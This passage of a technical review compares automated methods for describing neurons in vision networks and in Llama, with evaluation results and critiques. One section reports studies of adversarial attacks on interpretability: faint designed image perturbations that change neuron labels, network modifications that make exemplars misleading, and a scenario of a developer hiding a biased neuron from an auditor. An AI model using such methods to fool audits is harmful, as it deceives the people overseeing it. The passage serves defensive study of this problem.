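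A keyword search also lets people correct some of the captioner's errors. They can discard false matches by looking at the exemplars, as in the face audit, or delete neurons and see whether the network improves. Neither step finds relevant neurons whose captions lack the keyword, because people only check the neurons that the search returns. For example, a search for spectators would miss a neuron that responds to the crowd but that MILAN captions "athletes".

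Faces and text suit the captioner because annotators described them often. The experiments give little reason to expect the same success with spiders or collapsed lungs, because the captioner's vocabulary may not cover them. The experiments do support using MILAN to shortlist neurons for a familiar subject, if a person or a further experiment then checks the shortlist.

A captioner may not be necessary for that purpose. To find text neurons, a researcher could show the network pairs of photographs, one with text and one without, and record which neurons respond differently. None of the three experiments compares MILAN with this method or with Network Dissection. MILAN's advantage over a fixed list should be greatest when nobody knows what to look for, but the researchers chose the subject in advance for both the face and text searches.

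### Small changes to the probing images

Even a useful shortlist could depend on the probing images, which a researcher runs through the target network to find exemplars. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, altered these images slightly and labelled the neurons again. They tested Network Dissection and MILAN on a VGG16 trained on Places365 and a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Neither network is in MILANNOTATIONS.

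They first added random noise to every image, too faint for people to notice. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise had a standard deviation of .01 to .05. The table shows how many labels changed in VGG16's last convolutional layer:

| Standard deviation of noise | Network Dissection | MILAN |
|---|---|---|
| .01 | 0.8% | 18.4% |
| .02 | 6.1% | 28.7% |
| .05 | 17.6% | 41.8% |

The comparison is rough because the two columns define a change differently. For Network Dissection, any new label counts as a change. For MILAN, a caption counts as changed if its BERTScore against the original is .642 or less, a cutoff that Srivastava and colleagues chose by reading 500 pairs of captions. The cutoff gives some odd results, such as counting "containers" and "circular object" as different but "doors" and "wall" as the same.

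MILAN is probably less stable because it uses so few images. Noise can easily replace several of its 15 exemplars, whereas Network Dissection adds up overlaps across its whole image collection, so small disturbances can cancel out. The noise also reaches the captioner's image encoder, which could change a caption even if the exemplars stayed the same. Captioning the same 15 images with and without noise would separate these effects.

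Srivastava and colleagues then designed changes to alter a particular neuron's label. Let $a_{i,c}(x)$ be the average activation of neuron $i$ over the pixels of image $x$ that show concept $c$. To replace the current concept $c$ with a target $t$, they look for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; a_{i,c}(x+\delta) - a_{i,t}(x+\delta) \qquad \text{with } |\delta| \le \epsilon \text{ at every pixel}$$

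This makes the neuron respond less to the old concept and more to the new one. MILAN has no pixel labels to show where a concept is, so the neurons' activation masks from an unaltered run were used instead.

The next table compares designed changes of at most 4/255 per pixel, or about .016, with random noise of .02. The changes affected less than 10% of the images for Network Dissection and about 2% for MILAN, while the noise affected all of them. The MILAN columns give the average BERTScore between old and new captions, where 1 means no change:

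| VGG16 layer | Network Dissection labels changed, designed | MILAN similarity, designed | MILAN similarity, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_2 | 52% | .89 | .89 |
| conv3_3 | 58% | .73 | .89 |
| conv4_3 | 96% | .58 | .83 |
| conv5_3 | 96% | .46 | .83 |

According to the study's abstract, a small amount of noise changes up to 28% of MILAN's labels, and designed changes alter more than 80% of Network Dissection's. The designed attack also changed MILAN's captions a great deal, but forcing a chosen caption was harder and worked on at most 40% of VGG16's neurons.

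Srivastava and colleagues worry about an auditor who relies on images supplied by the developer of a biased network. The developer could hide a neuron that responds to skin colour by altering images in ways the auditor can't see. An auditor can avoid this attack by collecting the images independently, as Hernandez and colleagues did with ordinary ImageNet photographs, but benign noise in the images could still change the captions.

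Some of the reported caption changes would affect a keyword search. One caption went from "birds" to "human faces", and another from "signs and grids" to "red colored object with text". Others, such as "vehicle windows" becoming "car windows", would matter only for some keywords. Counts of face or text neurons might stay fairly steady if about as many captions gained the keyword as lost it, but nobody seems to have measured this.

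Independent images do not protect the auditor if the developer alters the network itself. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues, 2023) shows that someone can modify a convolutional network to change which images appear to explain a neuron. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) extends this work to circuits, the groups of connected neurons that researchers often interpret through synthetic images. Both papers study images rather than captions, but even a perfectly accurate captioner would mislead the auditor if the altered network produced misleading exemplars.

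## Do general vision-language models avoid the problem?

General vision-language models avoid part of the problem. Tools built on them need no descriptions of neurons from annotators, and they have beaten MILAN in most comparisons. But these models learned from human-written captions, researchers prompt them with human-written examples, and the tests often rely on people to rate a neuron's top images. Human habits can get into the descriptions at each of these points. Checking the descriptions against the neuron's activations can remove some of these habits.

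### The case against training on neuron descriptions

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* calls MILAN "modular, portable, and to a limited extent task-agnostic", but *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* reports that it is brittle and often performs poorly outside its training data. The second paper attributes these problems to training a model to imitate human descriptions from a fairly small dataset.

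Oikarinen and Weng also argue that their own method, which uses CLIP, should improve whenever somebody releases a better model of that kind, while MILAN can't really improve until somebody collects a new dataset. The claim about MILAN is slightly too strong, because DeViL put CLIP and a pretrained language model into a captioner trained on MILANNOTATIONS. But that raised the average BERTScore on new networks by only about .015, so their practical point mostly holds.

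### Two methods without annotators

Oikarinen and Weng's method, CLIP-Dissect, needs a collection of images and a list of possible labels, by default the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP turns both images and text into vectors, and the inner product of two vectors measures how well a label fits an image. CLIP-Dissect computes this for every pair, then looks for the label that best fits the images on which the neuron is most active. For label $t$ and neuron $k$, the score is

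$$\sum_{x} \log\big(1 + p(x \in B_k)\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\big) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

Here $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability CLIP assigns to label $t$ for image $x$, and $p(x \in B_k)$ is the chance that the image represents the neuron's concept. Oikarinen and Weng set this chance to .998 for the most activating image, lower it gradually to .97 for the 100th, and use zero for the rest.

This is a softened version of MILAN's weighted PMI, with CLIP in place of the annotators. CLIP-Dissect can set $\lambda$ to 1, because a label from a list can't be garbled. It also estimates $p(t)$ by averaging over the other neurons in the same layer, which makes the estimate depend on the target network, unlike MILAN's prior.

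CLIP-Dissect can name things that are missing from its images. Using CIFAR-100, which has no dogs or birds, it found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons in ResNet-50's output layer. For two heron neurons, the images that activated them most included dolphins and dinosaurs, and MILAN would probably have described the dolphins. CLIP-Dissect also labels five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN. However, it doesn't use information about where in an image the neuron fired, which makes low-level patterns harder to identify.

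Describe-and-Dissect generates its own phrases. It takes the neuron's top images, adds crops of the most active regions, and captions each one with BLIP, a general image-captioning model. GPT-3.5 Turbo then summarises the captions into five candidate descriptions. Stable Diffusion generates ten images for each candidate, and the method runs them through the target network. It then scores each candidate by multiplying two numbers and picks the candidate with the highest score. The first number ranks the candidates by how strongly their images activate the neuron, from 4 for the strongest to 0 for the weakest. The second is how closely the candidate's images resemble the neuron's original top images, as measured by CLIP.

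Describe-and-Dissect takes about 39 seconds per neuron. At that rate, it would need about 42 hours to label the 3,904 neurons in the five layers that CLIP-Dissect labels in four minutes, though the two timings come from different graphics cards.

The evidence that Describe-and-Dissect improves with better models is weaker than it seems. Replacing BLIP with BLIP-2 gave similar descriptions but missed some low-level patterns that BLIP had captured. Replacing both BLIP and GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o gave similar results in many examples and worse ones in others. Replacing only GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 Turbo seemed to help a lot, raising CLIP similarity to the correct class names from .638 to .761. But that test used only 26 output neurons, and the GPT-3.5 version had scored .760 on all 1,000 output neurons, so it may have done unusually badly on those 26. All of these models are at least two years old, so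 the tests can't show how much current ones would help.

### What people preferred

Describe-and-Dissect asked crowd workers to compare four methods on 800 neurons from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 200 from a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. Each worker saw the ten images that most activated a neuron, rated each method's description from 1 to 5, and chose the best. Three workers judged each neuron, giving 3,000 responses.

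| | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating, ResNet-50 | 3.14 | 3.21 | 3.67 | **4.15** |
| Mean rating, ResNet-18 | 3.33 | 3.14 | 3.52 | **4.14** |
| Chosen as best, ResNet-50 | 12.7% | 13.3% | 23.1% | **50.9%** |
| Chosen as best, ResNet-18 | 12.6% | 13.3% | 19.4% | **54.7%** |

MILAN's ratings are only about .5 to .6 above the rating for a random word, and Describe-and-Dissect's are about 1.5 above, judging by an earlier study with a similar scale. In that study, Oikarinen and Weng gave some neurons a random word from their list, and workers rated these descriptions 2.61 on average. The two scales seem comparable because CLIP-Dissect's real descriptions scored 3.57 in that study, close to their scores here.

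The ratings are noisy. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* reports discarding 813 of the 3,000 responses (27%) because the worker's choice of best description wasn't among those they had rated highest. A worker clicking at random would pass this check about 36% of the time. If everyone else always passed, about a fifth of the remaining responses would still be random clicks. Random clicks pull all four methods towards the same score, though, so they don't explain Describe-and-Dissect's lead.

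The choice of images could explain some of the gap. The researchers showed workers the images with the highest average activation, and they acknowledge that the highest peak activation would probably suit MILAN better. They also took the images from the results of their own method, Describe-and-Dissect, so it had generated its descriptions from the same images that workers judged. CLIP-Dissect also uses average activation, which makes its comparison with Describe-and-Dissect fairer, and Describe-and-Dissect still leads by .48 and .62.

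### An agent that runs experiments

Four of MILAN's six authors later worked on MAIA, a very different tool that lets a vision-language model experiment on a neuron (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024, *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*). The model, originally GPT-4V, writes short Python programs to retrieve the 15 images that most activate the neuron, generate new images, edit existing ones, and measure the neuron's response. It uses the results to revise its hypothesis and plan the next experiment. For example, MAIA can add antelope horns to a picture of a horse, or compare a bow tie on a pet with one on a child.

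Rott Shaham and colleagues used MAIA and MILAN to describe 100 neurons in each of three networks: ResNet152, DINO, and a ResNet-50 that serves as CLIP's image encoder. For a quarter of the neurons, human experts also wrote descriptions, using the same experimental tools as MAIA. The test then had these steps:

1. GPT-4 wrote prompts for seven images that should activate the neuron and seven that shouldn't, for each of the three descriptions.
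2. A separate copy of GPT-4 matched each description with the seven prompts that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it worst, out of all 42.
3. An image generator turned the prompts into pictures, and the researchers measured the neuron's response to them.

A good description should distinguish pictures that activate the neuron strongly from pictures that don't. MAIA outperformed MILAN on all three networks and often matched the experts. ResNet152 and DINO are both seed networks, so if this version of MILAN was trained on all of MILANNOTATIONS, its worse results on those two couldn't be a failure to transfer to new networks.

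The test may favour MAIA somewhat, since GPT-4 interprets the descriptions and a closely related model wrote MAIA's. MAIA can also try out its ideas on generated images before being graded on generated images. Comparing MAIA with the experts avoids this second problem, because the experts had the same tools.

Rott Shaham and colleagues also built artificial neurons with known correct descriptions, by giving an object detector text from MILANNOTATIONS that specified what to detect. An annotator's mistake doesn't affect the test, because the artificial neuron detects whatever the annotator wrote. According to the paper's abstract, MAIA's descriptions were comparable to the experts' for these neurons too.

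MAIA still needs supervision. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that it sometimes looks for evidence that confirms its first idea, or draws conclusions from too few images. It is also expensive. When another group ran it with GPT-4o, describing 100 ResNet-50 neurons cost about $65 and describing 100 transformer neurons cost about $116, roughly three to five times the cost per neuron of the human descriptions in MILANNOTATIONS.

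Later tools reuse MAIA's design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) introduces SAIA, which builds on MAIA's tools and can run on newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label sparse autoencoder features in up to 25 rounds of experiments, with a prompt short enough for models that run on local hardware.

### Testing beyond the top images

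The most informative recent comparison found no overall advantage for methods that use language models. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, an earlier version of *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) objected that previous rating studies showed only the images that activated each neuron most. They measured each description's correlation with the neuron's activations across the whole ImageNet validation set, because that metric had passed both of their earlier sanity checks.

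They first scored the methods automatically, using SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to judge whether each image contained the concept. They then paid crowd workers to judge images for the five best methods:

| Method | SigLIP, ResNet-50 | SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | Workers, ResNet-50 | Workers, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | **.241** | **.297** | **.178** | **.151** |
| CLIP-Dissect | .190 | .185 | .150 | .123 |
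| INVERT | .187 | .134 | .126 | .077 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | .153 | .105 | .158 | .067 |
| MAIA | .140 | .150 | .122 | .094 |
| Network Dissection | .124 | .034 | not tested | not tested |
| MILAN | .092 | .019 | not tested | not tested |

Linear Explanations describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, but the researchers limited it to one concept here. MILAN comes last on both networks. The transformer comparison isn't entirely fair to MILAN, because the neurons tested there give one number per image, and the researchers had to spread that number evenly over the image to make a map. This doesn't explain MILAN's result on ResNet-50, where it had proper maps.

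Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA focus on the strongest activations, so their descriptions are too specific to cover weaker ones. They also found these descriptions less consistent in quality. Linear Explanations was the only method in the crowd study designed to fit the whole range of activations. The researchers expect Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA to do better on sparse-autoencoder features, which more often respond to a single thing, but they didn't test this.

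The size of the lead for this version of Linear Explanations is hard to interpret because SigLIP supplied its labels, scored the automated test and helped choose the images that workers saw. The researchers needed help choosing images because workers misjudged 13% of them, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". For a concept that appears in one image out of 1,000, a single worker would produce about 150 false positives for every true positive.

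To correct for this, the researchers combined the workers' votes using Bayes' theorem. If $\alpha$ out of $m$ workers say that the concept is present, $\eta$ is their error rate, and $\pi$ is the probability before anyone votes, then

$$P(\text{present}) = \frac{(1-\eta)^{\alpha}\eta^{m-\alpha}\pi}{(1-\eta)^{\alpha}\eta^{m-\alpha}\pi + \eta^{\alpha}(1-\eta)^{m-\alpha}(1-\pi)}$$

The table's last two columns use $\pi = .01$ for every image, so even two "yes" votes give a probability of only 31%. The researchers also calculated a version that takes $\pi$ from SigLIP. If SigLIP gives an image a 50% chance of containing the concept, the same two votes raise the probability to 98%. Linear Explanations leads the next-best method by .02 to .03 in the table and by .03 to .05 when $\pi$ comes from SigLIP, so part of its lead may come from agreement with SigLIP. Describe-and-Dissect's poor results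 are harder to attribute to bias, since the same research group developed it.

### Descriptions of neurons in monkeys' brains

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) applied a similar approach to real neurons in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*. They described 438 neurons from macaque V1, an early visual area, and 205 from V4, a later one. They used a "digital twin", a network trained to predict each neuron's response, to find the 15 images out of 1.2 million that should activate the neuron most and the 15 that should activate it least. Gemini 3.0 Pro captioned the images and turned the captions into one description of what excites the neuron and another of what suppresses it. An image generator then produced new pictures from the descriptions.

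In V4, pictures of what should excite a neuron drove 96.1% of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images. Random photographs did this for about 10%. Pictures of what should suppress a neuron pushed 97.6% of V4 neurons below the 5th percentile, but only 56% of V1 neurons. Lad and colleagues suggest that some of V1's low-level features may be hard to put into words. Describe-and-Dissect has a similar limitation, because it turns images into text before identifying what they share.

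These responses are the digital twin's predictions, not new recordings from monkeys. Like CoSy, the test also fails to detect descriptions that are too narrow. Still, the method uses images that leave the neuron inactive, which MILAN's annotators never had.

### Where the annotators' habits go

Some human habits of description are already in the captions that general models learn from. CLIP-Dissect made the same "underwater" mistake as the annotators without using their descriptions. It also gave the label "zebra" to a neuron that Oikarinen and Weng think detects stripes, and it missed a neuron that responds to white backgrounds, which people rarely mention in captions.

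The same confusion can affect how researchers judge their own tools. For one neuron in ResNet-50's first residual stage, cropped images suggest "blue" and full images suggest "aquatic". *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* presents "aquatic" as the more nuanced description. But each position in that layer depends on a patch of about 35 × 35 pixels, so the neuron may well detect blue, or a watery texture, with no information about the rest of the scene.

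Lad and colleagues tried to limit omissions by asking Gemini for visual detail instead of a summary. They checked the captions by generating a picture from each one and comparing it with the original photograph. This check can detect when a caption leaves out an object, but probably not when it leaves out a property that the object usually has. A caption that mentions bananas without their colour would still produce yellow bananas, because the image generator has learned what bananas usually look like.

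Prompts can introduce new habits into the descriptions. Describe-and-Dissect gives GPT two human-written examples of good summaries, "multicolored textiles" and "red-themed scenes". In one set of 14 labels it produced for early-layer neurons, seven contain "-themed", among them "blue-themed designs" and "dark-themed imagery". GPT might use this construction anyway, but changing the example would easily test this. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) instructs a model to describe each neuron in one short, lower-case sentence with "no hedging", so the sentence can't express doubt, although a separate step scores it against new examples. But researchers can change a prompt in minutes, whereas changing the instructions behind MILANNOTATIONS would mean collecting the descriptions again.

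Human raters can then approve the same mistakes. If a neuron responds to blue but its top ten images all show the sea, the label "underwater" fits them all, and a rater has no reason to mark that label down. Oikarinen and colleagues also warn that crowd workers may favour simple descriptions over ones that need specialist knowledge.

Experiments on the neuron can catch mistakes that raters miss, but only if they include the right images. Describe-and-Dissect tests its five candidate descriptions on generated pictures, but underwater pictures are usually blue, so they would also activate a blue neuron. If "blue" isn't among the candidates, the test can't add it. In a small study with 400 ratings, this selection step raised the average rating from 3.84 to 3.97 but made no difference in the first stage, where confusions between colours and scenes seem most likely. MAIA could separate the colour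 from the scene by generating a blue wall and a brown river, but only if its underlying model proposes those images.

### Training on descriptions that machines wrote

Researchers who study language models have returned to training a describer, but with different training data. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, described all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. For each neuron in their training set, GPT-4o-mini proposed 50 descriptions based on the text excerpts that activated it most. A second model, the simulator, then used each description to predict the neuron's activations on other excerpts. The researchers kept the description with the best predictions:

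$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in \{h_1, \dots, h_{50}\}} \text{corr}\big(\sigma(x \mid h),\, \phi(x)\big)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the neuron's real activation on text $x$, and $\sigma(x \mid h)$ is the simulator's prediction of it from description $h$. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to produce the winning descriptions directly, then trained a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct explainer on its output.

Selecting among proposals can make a large difference. For a neuron that responds to word fragments such as "ab" in "stab", one of five proposals identified the fragments and scored .86, while the other four scored between .01 and .28.

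This changes what training rewards. MILAN's captioner gets a lower loss by repeating a common human mistake, while Choi and colleagues' explainer learns a mistaken description only if it predicted activations better than the alternatives. How well this filters out mistakes depends on the texts used for scoring, in this case 20 top-activating excerpts and five random ones. In a vision version of this test, "underwater" and "blue areas" would score about equally if the top-activating images were all underwater and none of the random images was blue.

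The machine descriptions averaged .61 on this score and human-written ones averaged .55, but this doesn't show that the machine descriptions are better, because the researchers used the same simulator to pick each one from 25 candidates. The whole procedure costs about 4.6 cents per neuron, far less than MAIA. The small Llama explainer also scored higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini it had learned from, so a trained describer can still compete with a general model when its training data are good.

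Choi and colleagues' results concern neurons in one language model, so they don't show whether the explainer would work as well on another. Like MILAN's captioner, the explainer receives only the inputs that activate a neuron most. Another model's neurons could respond to kinds of text that the explainer wasn't trained to describe.
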